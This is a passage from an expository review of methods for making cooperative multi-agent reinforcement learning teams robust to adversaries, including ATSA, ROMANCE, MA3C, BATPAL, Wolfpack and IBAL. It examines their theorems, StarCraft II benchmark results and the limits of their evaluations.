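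Separate advice for each agent can again lead to overfitting. Suppose two agents must choose the same action out of two, and the adversary can make either or both of them switch. The attack works only if exactly one agent switches. An adversary that tosses one coin to decide which agent to redirect always succeeds. If it tosses a separate coin for each agent, it succeeds only half the time, because otherwise both agents switch or neither does. It can always succeed by redirecting the same agent every time, but then the team can overfit to attacks on that agent.

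### What ATSA's theorem covers

Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum within *factorised maximum-entropy* multi-agent learning, and that this leads to the optimal adversary. "Maximum-entropy" means that the objective includes the entropy bonus. "Factorised" means that the method builds the value of a joint action from values for the individual agents, so it does not have to learn a value for every combination of actions separately.

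The optimum holds only for that objective. In the three-action example, the director's best policy at a temperature of 0.1 leaves the team with a 51.3% chance of winning, although a deterministic attack would cut it to 48%. An entropy-seeking director therefore finds the worst case only if its temperature falls to zero or all its options do equal damage. Factorisation can limit the director further because the best random attack on a team may require choices that depend on one another, as the coin-toss example shows.

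Convergence proofs for maximum-entropy learning usually assume that the learner faces an unchanging environment and can calculate its values exactly. The director's environment is unchanging only if the protagonist is frozen, but in ATSA the protagonist learns at the same time. Even if the director is guaranteed to find its best advice against one version of the team, training could still cycle between versions, and the team might not become robust. Liu and colleagues' result on fast-learning adversaries comes closer to guaranteeing robustness, but it excludes corrupted observations.

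### The reported results and what would test them

Zhou and colleagues, who developed ATSA, tested it on StarCraft II tasks and in autonomous-driving scenarios. They report that it withstood diverse perturbations of observations, outperformed the best existing methods, and performed very well without perturbations. They attribute the diversity of the attacks to the director's entropy objective. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

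Two later papers had reason to consider ATSA, but neither tests its results. *SAJA* (2025) presents an attack on observations and actions together and tests it on teams with three defences: M3DDPG and multi-agent versions of PA-AD and ATLA. ATSA, which had appeared three months earlier, is not among them. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites ATSA only as earlier work on uncertain observations.

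Even a successful rerun would leave open whether advice or randomness deserves the credit. The existing methods fill all four combinations:

| | Trained only to do damage | Also trained for high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary acts directly** | ATLA | *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* |
| **Director advises a generator** | PA-AD | ATSA |

The four methods' published results come from different tasks, so they cannot be compared directly. A controlled experiment would train the same StarCraft II team in all four ways, with equal budgets and computing time, and then train new adversaries against each resulting team. If PA-AD and ATSA did equally well, the advice would account for the gain. If both random adversaries beat the other two, randomness would be the better explanation. It would also help to give the direct adversaries access to the protagonist's gradients,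 since PA-AD's advantage over direct search came partly from that access.

The new adversaries should include some with a different generator. A generator that calculates its perturbation from gradients may always use the same false features to provoke a given action. In the three-action example, the agent could learn to distrust its health reading but still retreat when the adversary falsified another feature, such as the number of enemies. The team would then have overfitted to the generator, even though the director had varied its advice as intended.

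Lee and colleagues object more broadly to adversaries that aim only to lower the team's value, as ATSA's director does apart from its entropy bonus. They argue that such adversaries may never produce the breakdowns in coordination that occur when agents lose sight of one another. Their own method needs no advice about actions. It repeatedly divides the team into two groups, estimates how much each feature of one group's observations depends on the other group's actions (their mutual information), and sets the most dependent features to zero. It also avoids searching through all possible perturbations, because it calculates the scores for individual features and agents once and reuses them for every division.

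In a StarCraft II example with one agent in the first group and seven in the second, the method masked 35 of the single agent's features. The high-scoring features matched those describing its teammates, so the attack effectively hid the rest of the team from it. Searching for one bad action at a time does not particularly steer a director toward this attack.

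## Training against populations of adversaries

A director that searches for one bad action at a time may never find attacks that unfold over many steps. The team can instead train against an *adversary population*, a set of adversaries from which one is picked for each game.

A stochastic adversary is a single policy that makes a new random choice at every time step, whereas a member of a population usually attacks for a whole game. The two are equivalent in the invented two-attack game, where the adversary makes only one choice. Picking at random between a member that always uses A and one that always uses B is the same as tossing a coin to choose the attack. In a longer game, a member can carry out a plan, such as luring one agent away before the others need its help, which new random choices at every step would probably disrupt. The team also has time in a longer game to work out which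 member it faces.

A population also makes the mix of attacks easier to control. A stochastic adversary uses A and B about equally often only at the right temperature, whereas with a population the designer can pick each member half the time.

### Training on past attacks

A population can also include adversaries from earlier in training, which stops the cycling in the two-attack game. Suppose the algorithm stores every attack it finds and trains the team on the average of them:

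1. The archive contains only attack A, so the team learns counter-A.
2. Attack B does the most damage to counter-A, so the algorithm adds it. As before, the best reply to an even mix of A and B is the cautious policy, so the team learns it.
3. The cautious policy wins 60% against either attack, so the adversary can't find anything worse, and the team has no reason to change.

Without the archive, the team would have trained only on B in the second step and learned counter-B.

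Duplicate attacks can undo this. In the third step, the adversary does equally well with either attack, so it might produce A again. If the archive stores it as a third attack, two-thirds of the training games use A. Counter-A then wins 63.3% of games on average, more than the cautious policy's 60%, and the team goes back to the narrow counter. An archive therefore needs a way to detect duplicates.

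### Why members become alike

A population in which every member is still learning can fill up with duplicates. If the only reward is for damage, all the members have the same goal, and one attack is often the best way to reach it. Suppose the ordinary policy won only 20% of its games against B. Every member that trained well would learn B, the team would learn counter-B, and every member would then switch to A, so ten adversaries would go through the same cycle as one.

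RAP, the population method that did well in Vinitsky and colleagues' swap test, relies on random starting weights to keep its members different. Some evidence suggests that this isn't enough for teams. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) plots the behaviour of adversaries trained on the SMAC map 3m. Those from a plain population clustered in a few areas, while those from ROMANCE, the paper's own method, spread widely. The plot reduces complex behaviour to two dimensions, so it suggests clustering but doesn't measure it.

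To reward variety directly, an algorithm needs a number for it. ROMANCE uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $v_j$ is the probability distribution over adversary $j$'s choices in some state, and $\bar v$ is the average of the $n$ adversaries' distributions, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(v_j \,\|\, \bar v\right)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Two adversaries that always attack the same agent have a divergence of 0. Two that always attack different agents have a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a pair.

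This measures the adversaries' choices, not their effects. On 3m, where the team consists of three identical Marines, an adversary that always attacks the first Marine counts as completely different from one that always attacks the second, even if the team could respond to both in the same way.

### How ROMANCE works

In ROMANCE, an adversary can override the team's actions only a limited number of times per game, for example eight on the 2s3z map. Yuan and colleagues impose this limit because unlimited attacks might make the team's task impossible.

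The adversary learns only whom to attack and when. A fixed rule then makes the victim take the action with the lowest value in the victim's own Q-function. Like policy advice, this splits the search into a part that needs long-term learning and a part that doesn't. On 2s3z, the adversary has six choices at each time step (one of the five agents, or nobody) instead of about 50 combinations of agent and action. The drawback is that all the adversaries share the rule, so they can differ only in whom they attack and when.

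An adversary with eight overrides may waste them all in the opening seconds. ROMANCE discourages this by penalizing the adversary for departing from a reference distribution, which assigns 95% probability to doing nothing and divides the other 5% equally among the agents. The adversary therefore follows the exponential rule for reference distributions, with a temperature of 0.04. On 2s3z, each agent has a reference probability of 1%, so the adversary is as likely to attack a particular agent as to wait only if the long-run value of attacking exceeds that of waiting by 0.04 × ln 95, or about 0.18. It tends to save its overrides for moments when they do more damage than that.

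Training runs for 800 rounds, which the researchers call generations. In each one:

1. The algorithm selects four adversaries from an archive of up to 15, favouring those that do the most damage.
2. With the team frozen, the four adversaries play and learn. Their objective rewards damage and a high Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the algorithm measures in the states where at least one of them attacks.
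3. With the adversaries frozen, the team plays against all four and learns with QMIX.
4. The algorithm compares each updated adversary to the most similar one in the archive. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the new one joins. Otherwise the algorithm keeps one of the two at random. If the archive is full, the oldest adversary leaves.

The last step prevents the duplication seen in the two-attack game, because a second copy of A could only replace the first. The archive can still lose an attack when it drops its oldest member. An adversary's damage score also depends on the team it faced, so it becomes outdated as the team learns.

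### ROMANCE's results

Yuan and colleagues tested ROMANCE on six SMAC maps with five random seeds. Their hardest test used new adversaries from extra runs of ROMANCE's adversary training. The table gives average win rates against those adversaries, in percent.

| Map | Overrides per game | No adversary | Random attacks | One adversary (RARL) | Plain population (RAP) | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
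| 2s3z | 8 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 3m | 4 | 20.7 | 66.2 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 30.9 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 90.5 |
| 8m | 5 | 42.7 | 55.6 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| MMM | 8 | 37.9 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 84.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 6 | 35.2 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 66.5 |

The pseudocode in Yuan and colleagues' appendix shows that the versions of RARL and RAP tested here used the same kind of adversary as ROMANCE, one that attacks sparingly. The last three columns therefore differ mainly in the number of adversaries and how they are kept varied. Across the six maps, the average win rate is 58% with one adversary (RARL), 70% with a plain population (RAP) and 83% with ROMANCE. On 2s3z and 3s_vs_3z, most of the benefit of a population came from keeping it varied. ROMANCE's advantage over RAP was not statistically significant on two of the six maps.

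On MMM and 1c3s5z, training against one learned adversary gave worse results than training against random attacks. These maps have the most varied mixes of units, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that mixed teams overfit easily to one type of attacker.

The test favours ROMANCE because its own method produced the test adversaries. These were new to every team, but they were probably more like the adversaries that ROMANCE's teams had trained against than those the other teams had faced. When the researchers overrode actions at random instead, ROMANCE was significantly better than RAP on only one map. This result is inconclusive, however, because random attacks are weak. Training new adversaries against each finished team would be a better test.

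On 2s3z, ROMANCE also held up better when the adversary had 14 overrides instead of the eight used in training. ROMANCE's teams won 41.5% of their games, compared with 18.6% for RARL's and 14.0% for RAP's. Results on 3s_vs_3z also suggest that the diversity reward helps. Teams did noticeably worse when Yuan and colleagues set the reward's weight to zero or close to it, while larger values all worked about equally well.

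### MA3C for corrupted messages

Some of the same researchers built MA3C, a counterpart for teams that communicate (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*). The adversary can corrupt every message between agents. A team of 11 has 110 one-way channels, too many for one policy to learn to attack easily, so MA3C treats the adversary as a team with one member for each real agent. Each member sees what its agent sees and corrupts the messages that agent sends. All members share the same reward, the negative of the real team's reward.

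MA3C measures diversity by each adversary's effect on the team. The algorithm records games under each adversary and trains a neural network to compress each game into a short list of numbers. Another network must be able to predict what happens next from that list. Two adversaries count as different if their lists, averaged over several games, are far apart. This avoids ROMANCE's problem with interchangeable victims, because attacks that make the team behave the same way count as similar. The population contains 20 adversaries, and the algorithm retrains a quarter of them at each update. A retrained adversary that differs enough from the existing ones replaces the oldest member. If it is too similar to an existing one, the more damaging of the two stays.

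One of the tests was Gold Panner, a game the researchers designed in which agents must gather at a piece of gold that only one of them can see at first. When new adversaries attacked, the MA3C team's performance fell by 7%. Removing the diversity mechanism, which makes the method similar to RAP, increased the drop to 21%. Keeping the mechanism but compressing the games with a simpler network, which made the measure of diversity worse, led to a drop of 19%, only slightly better than having no mechanism.

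### Working out which adversary is present

ROMANCE and MA3C train a team to do well on average across the population. A team that could recognise its adversary might do better. In the two-attack game, a team that always recognised the attack and chose the right counter would win 90% of its games, compared with 60% for the cautious policy. With the wrong counter it would win only 10%, so guessing is better than playing cautiously only if more than 62.5% of the guesses are right.

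*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* applies this idea to a team in which an adversary may have taken over one agent. Its method, EIR-MAPPO, models this as a game in which a random draw before play decides which agent, if any, the adversary controls. Each agent starts with a prior belief about who is compromised, updates it with Bayes' rule as it observes the others, and acts on the updated belief. The paper argues that earlier methods in effect act on the prior throughout, which can make teams too cautious towards agents that are still cooperating.

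The paper proves that, given unlimited time, the beliefs converge to the truth, and a policy that uses them does at least as well as one that uses only the prior. The proof doesn't cover the opening of a short SMAC battle, when the agents have made few observations.

In EIR-MAPPO, agents form beliefs only about which agent is compromised. For each agent that could be compromised, the team trains against one adversary that tries to do as much damage as possible. If the real adversary behaves differently, the team may correctly identify the compromised agent and still respond badly.

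### How BATPAL sorts adversaries by severity

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) extends the beliefs to how the compromised agent behaves. Its method, BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning), groups adversaries by how much they harm a *reference team*, a team trained first, without attacks.

Let $V_{\max}$ be the reference team's expected return when every agent cooperates. Let $V_{\min}$ be its return when one agent does the most damage it can. If an adversary ρ controls that agent and reduces the return to $V^{\pi_0,\rho}$, its *severity* is

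$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V^{\pi_0,\rho}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

An adversary that does no harm has a severity of 0, and the most damaging has a severity of 1. BATPAL divides this scale into $K$ equal bands. Measuring every adversary against the same reference team keeps the scale fixed while the team in training changes.

Within each band, the algorithm looks for the adversary that does the most damage to the team in training. This damage can be very different from the damage to the reference team, which determines the band. An attack that barely affects the reference team belongs in the mildest band, even if it ruins the team in training because of a habit that team has picked up. A search for the most damaging attack overall might miss this attack, but the search within the mildest band can find it.

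The algorithm has to keep each adversary inside its band. If the band covers reference returns between $l$ and $h$, and π is the current team, the adversary minimises

$$V^{\pi,\rho} - \lambda \log\left(V^{\pi_0,\rho} - l\right) - \lambda \log\left(h - V^{\pi_0,\rho}\right)$$

The first term is the current team's return. The other two grow without limit as the adversary nears either edge of the band, and λ sets how strongly they push it back. If the adversary ends up outside the band or very close to an edge, the next update does not depend on the current team and moves the adversary back towards the middle.

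A round of training has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a victim and a band at random, or no adversary at all.
2. The current team plays a batch of games with that adversary in control of the victim. A recurrent neural network reads what each agent has observed and done, and estimates the probability of each victim and band. The agent's policy takes these probabilities as an extra input.
3. If there is an adversary, it also plays a batch of games with the reference team, which shows how severe it is.
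4. The algorithm updates the team and the adversary. It also corrects the belief network by comparing its estimates to the true victim and band, which are known in training.

Kazari and Dán explain that the adversary should learn at least as fast as the team so that it stays close to its most damaging behaviour. In their experiments, however, both had the same learning rate, and each round updated only one of the four adversary networks, so each adversary received far fewer updates than the team. Liu and colleagues' proof for fast-learning adversaries requires more updates for the adversary than for the team.

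### The regret bound for four bands

A team's *regret* against an adversary is the return of the best possible team against that adversary minus its own return. Kazari and Dán prove that a team with the best worst-case return for band $k$ has a regret of at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\left(V_{\max} - V_{\min}\right)$$

On 2s3z they used 15.3 for $V_{\max}$ and 4 for $V_{\min}$, a range of 11.3. With four bands, the bound works out as follows.

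| Band | Severity | Reference team's return | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 12.5 to 15.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 9.7 to 12.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 6.8 to 9.7 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 4.0 to 6.8 | 11.3 |

With a single band, the bound would be 11.3 for every adversary, so a team that prepares only for the worst case may do very badly against a mild attack. Preparing for each band separately prevents this but does not improve the guarantee against the most severe attacks.

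No team can earn more than $V_{\max}$, and in band $k$ the reference team loses at most $k/K$ of the range, so the reference team satisfies the bound without any adversarial training. The team with the best worst case for that band must also satisfy it, because its worst case is at least as good as the reference team's. Preparing band by band therefore doesn't sacrifice the reference team's protection against mild attacks, but the proof doesn't show that the training adds any protection.

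The bound also assumes that the agents can see the full state, and it applies to a separate policy for each victim and band. BATPAL instead trains one policy that has to infer the victim and the band.

Kazari and Dán also prove that adversaries from different bands must behave differently on average, but the guaranteed difference is small. With four bands, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the lower bound on their average Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most about 0.04, roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 64% of the time.

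Severity bands also don't guarantee different kinds of attack. If the reference team in the two-attack game plays the ordinary policy, A and B both cut its win rate from 95% to 30%, so both have a severity of 1. The top band would contain both attacks but have only one adversary, which could switch between them as the team changed.

### BATPAL's results under attack

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with four bands on two SMAC maps, 2s3z and MMM, and on two other tasks. One is level-based foraging, in which agents collect food that often takes several of them to lift. The other is the navigation task in which three agents must cover three landmarks.

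They compared BATPAL with an ordinary MAPPO team and three robust methods: EIR-MAPPO, a version of RAP for teams, and Gen-Maxmin. The last is their adaptation of Liu and colleagues' method, in which the adversary controls its victim half the time. Each of the ten test adversaries takes over one agent. Four came from BATPAL's training, three came from the other robust methods, and three were new to every team. Of the new ones, ACT tries to do as much damage as possible, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to avoid suspicious behaviour, DYN-2 more so.

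The SMAC scores are win rates. The other scores are rewards, scaled so that 0 is about the worst result and 1 about the best. "Known type" is a team that trained against the same adversary it faces, so its score is a rough upper limit.

| Task | Adversary | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | ACT | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
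| Foraging | DYN-1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Foraging | DYN-2 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Foraging | Lowest of all ten | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Navigation | ACT | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Navigation | DYN-1 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Navigation | DYN-2 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Navigation | Lowest of all ten | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
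| 2s3z | ACT | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 2s3z | DYN-1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 2s3z | DYN-2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 2s3z | Lowest of all ten | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| MMM | ACT | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| MMM | DYN-1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| MMM | DYN-2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
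| MMM | Lowest of all ten | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

Excluding the known-type teams, BATPAL scored highest in 11 of the 12 tests with new adversaries, and in all four tasks its worst score was higher than any other team's worst score. Its lead was large on 2s3z and small on MMM. Against ACT on 2s3z, it came within three points of the known-type team, which fits Kazari and Dán's description of its regret as almost zero against various unseen attacks. Against DYN-1, however, it was 31 points behind.

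The results also show how badly the other teams had overfitted. On 2s3z, Gen-Maxmin won 64% of its games against its own adversary, 4% against EIR-MAPPO's, 1% against RAP's and 0% against BATPAL's third-band adversary. Each of these adversaries controls one agent, so Gen-Maxmin's overfitting gap was at least 64 percentage points. RAP won 58% against its own adversaries and 8% against BATPAL's fourth-band adversary, a gap of at least 50 points, even though it had trained against a population.

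Kazari and Dán also say that BATPAL almost always did better than the other robust teams against the adversaries those teams had trained with, but their figures show this in only seven of 12 comparisons. Gen-Maxmin was better against its own adversary in three of the four tasks. BATPAL traded some performance against particular adversaries for steadier results overall.

On another map, 11m, RAP had a better worst case than BATPAL. RAP won at least 40% of its games against each of the seven adversaries tested, while BATPAL won only 29% against EIR-MAPPO's adversary.

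The new adversaries appear to be the same for every method. If so, none was trained specifically against BATPAL's finished team, and the lowest scores may overestimate its worst-case performance. An adversary could also learn to mislead the belief network, for instance by behaving like one from a milder band before doing serious damage. DYN-2 avoids suspicion in general but wasn't trained to mislead this network.

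Kazari and Dán also tested pretrained ROMANCE teams on 2s3z. The teams won 23% of their games against the mildest of BATPAL's adversaries and 5% to 8% against the others. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because ROMANCE prepares a team for a few forced actions, not for a teammate that an adversary controls for the whole game.

### Variety without adaptation

To find out which parts of BATPAL mattered, Kazari and Dán replaced them one at a time. In one version, the team trained against four fixed adversaries instead of four that kept learning. The researchers chose fixed adversaries that differed in how they balanced doing damage with avoiding suspicion. The table shows scores against three adversaries that none of these teams had trained against. "Gen-M." is the adversary from Gen-Maxmin's training.

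| Version | 2s3z: ACT | 2s3z: DYN-1 | 2s3z: Gen-M. | Navigation: ACT | Navigation: DYN-1 | Navigation: Gen-M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Four fixed adversaries | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| No belief network | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| True type supplied | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| No limit on update size | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

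On 2s3z, training against four varied, fixed adversaries gave the team some protection against ACT, which an ordinary MAPPO team never beat. Against DYN-1, it raised the win rate only from 10% to 14%, even though DYN-1 came from the same training method as the fixed adversaries.

The likely reason is that the adversaries are fixed. The team can find a policy that beats all four, and none of them will change to exploit its remaining weaknesses. If this explanation is right, the team can still overfit to a set of fixed adversaries, even a varied one.

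The experiment can't prove this explanation because it changed two things at once: the fixed adversaries didn't adapt, and they didn't come from separate severity bands. Two more versions of the experiment would separate the causes, one with fixed adversaries from each band and one with adversaries that kept learning but had no bands. RAP is close to the second version, but it also lacks a belief network.

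The size of the effect is uncertain too. On the navigation task, fixed adversaries lowered the team's performance by only three to 13 points. On 2s3z, BATPAL was sensitive to the number of bands. With three bands, it won 16% of its games against ACT, while the team that trained against four fixed adversaries won 42%.

The last version in the table lacks the mechanism that limits how much an adversary can change in one update. Without it, adversaries tended to jump out of their bands and the team did worse in every test, which suggests that the bands help.

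### What the belief network adds

Removing the belief network cut the win rate against ACT on 2s3z from 72% to 33%. Without this network, the policy receives no estimate of which adversary is present, so it must use a response that works reasonably well against all of them.

Giving the policy the true victim and band instead of an estimate hardly improved results on 2s3z, although it helped against DYN-1 on the navigation task. Kazari and Dán explain that a band describes how severe an attack is, not what the adversary does. A team that always knows the band can learn one specific reply to the adversary it meets in that band during training. A new adversary in the same band may behave quite differently, and the reply then fails.

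The two-attack game suggests a further reason. A team that is always told which attack to expect never learns the cautious policy because it never needs it. A team that is unsure has to play cautiously until it is at least 62.5% sure which attack it faces, and it can fall back on that policy when it meets something unfamiliar.

### The cost of more adversaries

The adversaries share the training games, so adding more gives each one less practice. A larger population can also make some attacks too rare to affect the team's training, so the team overfits to the common ones.

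The experiments suggest that a handful of adversaries is often enough. When Yuan and colleagues varied the number of adversaries that ROMANCE's team faced in each round on 2s3z, the team's win rate against new adversaries was 66% with two, 69% with three, 82% with four, and around 80% with five or six. MA3C did about as well in Gold Panner with five adversaries as with 20. With BATPAL, going from three bands to four made a large difference on 2s3z, but a fifth band generally brought small gains.

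BATPAL took between 2.4 and 4.2 times as long to train as an ordinary MAPPO team, and 12% to 28% longer than RAP. Part of the extra work comes from the games with the reference team, which use half of the parallel simulations. Kazari and Dán measured how many time steps BATPAL needed to reach a set level of performance. On 2s3z, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of bands, and it grew more slowly in the other tasks.

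### More than one compromised agent

EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL both assume that an adversary controls at most one agent, the same one for the whole game. ROMANCE's adversaries can switch victims, but they can force only a few actions. Neither assumption covers an adversary that takes over several agents at once.

Kazari and Dán extended BATPAL to several compromised agents by treating them as one large agent with a single severity. BATPAL then has to distinguish many more combinations of victims and band. On MMM, which has ten agents, four bands give 40 combinations with one victim and 480 with three, because there are 120 possible groups of three.

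They trained a team on MMM for three compromised agents and compared it to Gen-Maxmin and RAP. They left out EIR-MAPPO because its design allows only one victim.

| Compromised agents | Adversary | BATPAL | Gen-Maxmin | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | BATPAL's band 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 2 | DYN-1 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 2 | ACT | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | BATPAL's band 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
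| 3 | DYN-1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | ACT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BATPAL kept most of its lead, but its win rate against ACT fell from 89% with one compromised agent to 32% with two and 0% with three. Kazari and Dán think the task becomes too hard for any policy at that point. The score of a team trained against this exact adversary would show whether they are right, but Kazari and Dán don't report one for three compromised agents.

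## Robustness to kinds of attack absent from training

In the BATPAL experiments, the new adversaries took over teammates, as the training adversaries had. A team may also face a kind of attack it has not seen before, such as false observations after training only against forced actions.

An attack is of a new kind if it changes something the training adversary couldn't change, affects more agents than that adversary could, or makes larger changes. A team that fails against such an attack hasn't necessarily overfitted, and better training against the kind it has already seen may not help.

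### Why variety within one kind may not help

Suppose two agents guard a passage, and each can follow one of two policies. An agent that *watches* moves to cover any gap its teammate leaves. An agent that *keeps to the plan* stays at its post whatever its teammate does. The win rates in this example are invented.

| Policy | No attack | Teammate's actions forced | Teammate hidden from view |
|---|---|---|---|
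| Watch | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Keep to the plan | 90% | 40% | 75% |

Training against attacks that force a teammate's actions teaches the other agents to watch that teammate. A more varied population of attackers, which force different actions at different moments, strengthens this habit because watching is a good response to all of them. But watching fails when an attack hides the teammate, so as the team gets better at handling forced actions, it relies more on information that this other kind of attack removes.

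### The Wolfpack attack and WALL

ROMANCE's adversaries force one agent at a time, which leaves the others free to help the victim. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that also targets the helpers. It has three stages:

1. A model of the game predicts how far an attack starting at each of the next 20 time steps would lower the team's value. The attacker is more likely to start now if now is one of the most damaging moments.
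2. The attacker picks one agent at random and forces it to take the action with the lowest value for the team.
3. Over the next three time steps, the attacker forces the teammates that would adjust most to the first attack.

To find those teammates, the algorithm takes one gradient step on each agent's Q-values in the direction that would make up for the lost team value. It turns the old and new Q-values into probabilities and selects the agents with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

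On the map MMM, the Wolfpack attack can force 26 actions per game, while ROMANCE overrides eight. Wolfpack strikes twice for four time steps each, so its eight steps match ROMANCE's eight overrides, but it forces the actions of four helpers at once.

WALL is a QMIX team trained against Wolfpack. Averaged over six SMAC maps, WALL won 93.4% of its games under new Wolfpack attacks, compared with 59.1% for ROMANCE and 39.4% for ordinary QMIX. Under ROMANCE's type of attack, WALL won 93.6% and ROMANCE won 87.5%. A team trained against random forced actions won 63.5% under Wolfpack, slightly more than ROMANCE, although its results varied widely between runs. ROMANCE's deliberately varied training attacks gave no clear advantage over random ones when several agents were attacked together.

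Lee and colleagues also tested which parts of the attack made the team robust, using the maps 8m and MMM. Choosing the first victim at random produced more robust teams than choosing the most damaging victim, even though choosing the most damaging one sometimes made the attack stronger. The temperature that controls the timing of the attacks also affected robustness. When it was very low, the attacks always came at the same few moments and the team became less robust to other attacks, and when it was very high, the attacks mostly missed the important moments. These results support training a team against a moderately random adversary, which most of the single-agent studies could only suggest.

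### How IBAL separates a team

Three of the four people who developed IBAL, the method that hides parts of a team from each other, had also worked on Wolfpack. IBAL trains a team against an *interaction-breaking* attack, which tries to cut the influence of one group of agents on another. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two groups' actions, $o'_1$ is what the first group sees next and $h$ is the shared history, the influence is

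$$I(o'_1, a_1; a_2 \mid h) = I(o'_1; a_2 \mid a_1, h) + I(a_1; a_2 \mid h)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. The first term on the right measures how much the second group's actions affect what the first group sees. The second term measures how closely the two groups' actions are coordinated. Masking observations reduces the first term, and forcing actions reduces the second.

A training game goes as follows:

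1. The algorithm draws a small group of agents at random, up to a maximum size $K$ of at most half the team. The remaining agents form the other group.
2. At each time step, it sets to zero the features that tell each group most about the other.
3. The agents choose their actions from these masked observations.
4. With some probability, the algorithm replaces the small group's actions with those that reveal least about the other group's actions.
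5. After the game, QMIX learns from the result and the algorithm updates its estimates of mutual information. If the team wins at least 80% of its games, forced actions can become more frequent.

On 2s3z, masking removes 32 of the 80 features of an agent that is alone in the small group. SMAC already uses zeros for units that are dead or out of sight, so a masked teammate looks the same as a missing one.

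Lee and colleagues compared the actions forced by the interaction-breaking attack with those forced by attacks that minimise the team's estimated value. The value-based attacks often made agents move back and forth. They attribute this to QMIX's mixing network, which can give unreliable values for suboptimal actions. The interaction-breaking attack consistently made Marines retreat when they should have advanced, and it drove the Medivac, a healing unit, away from injured allies. ROMANCE and WALL both use QMIX's values to choose harmful actions, so varying which agents are attacked and when doesn't remove this weakness.

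### Tests across kinds of attack

Lee and colleagues trained nine types of team for 10 million time steps each and tested them under attacks generated with new random seeds. One of the attacks, FGSM, uses a single gradient step to change each feature of one randomly chosen agent by 0.1. The table gives mean win rates, in percent, over the six SMAC maps in the paper's appendix.

| Training | FGSM | ROMANCE's attack | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
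|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
| Random observation noise | 87 | 73 | 55 | 5 |
| FGSM | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 |
| ATLA | 91 | 68 | 63 | 11 |
| ROMANCE | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
| WALL | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| IBAL | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

Teams trained on FGSM won 97% of their games under FGSM but only 9% under the interaction-breaking attack. WALL's win rate fell from 92% under Wolfpack to 14% under the interaction-breaking attack. IBAL did well under all four attacks, including three it had not trained on, though WALL outperformed it under Wolfpack on four of the six maps.

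These results are good evidence that robustness to the older attacks doesn't protect a team from this one, but weaker evidence that IBAL is robust in general. The same researchers designed both the attack and the defence, as they had with Wolfpack and WALL. WALL had the highest average under every attack in its original tests, but the researchers' next attack easily defeated it. None of the attacks on IBAL came from an adversary trained to exploit the finished team, so its worst-case performance could be much lower than 86%.

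### Losing a teammate altogether

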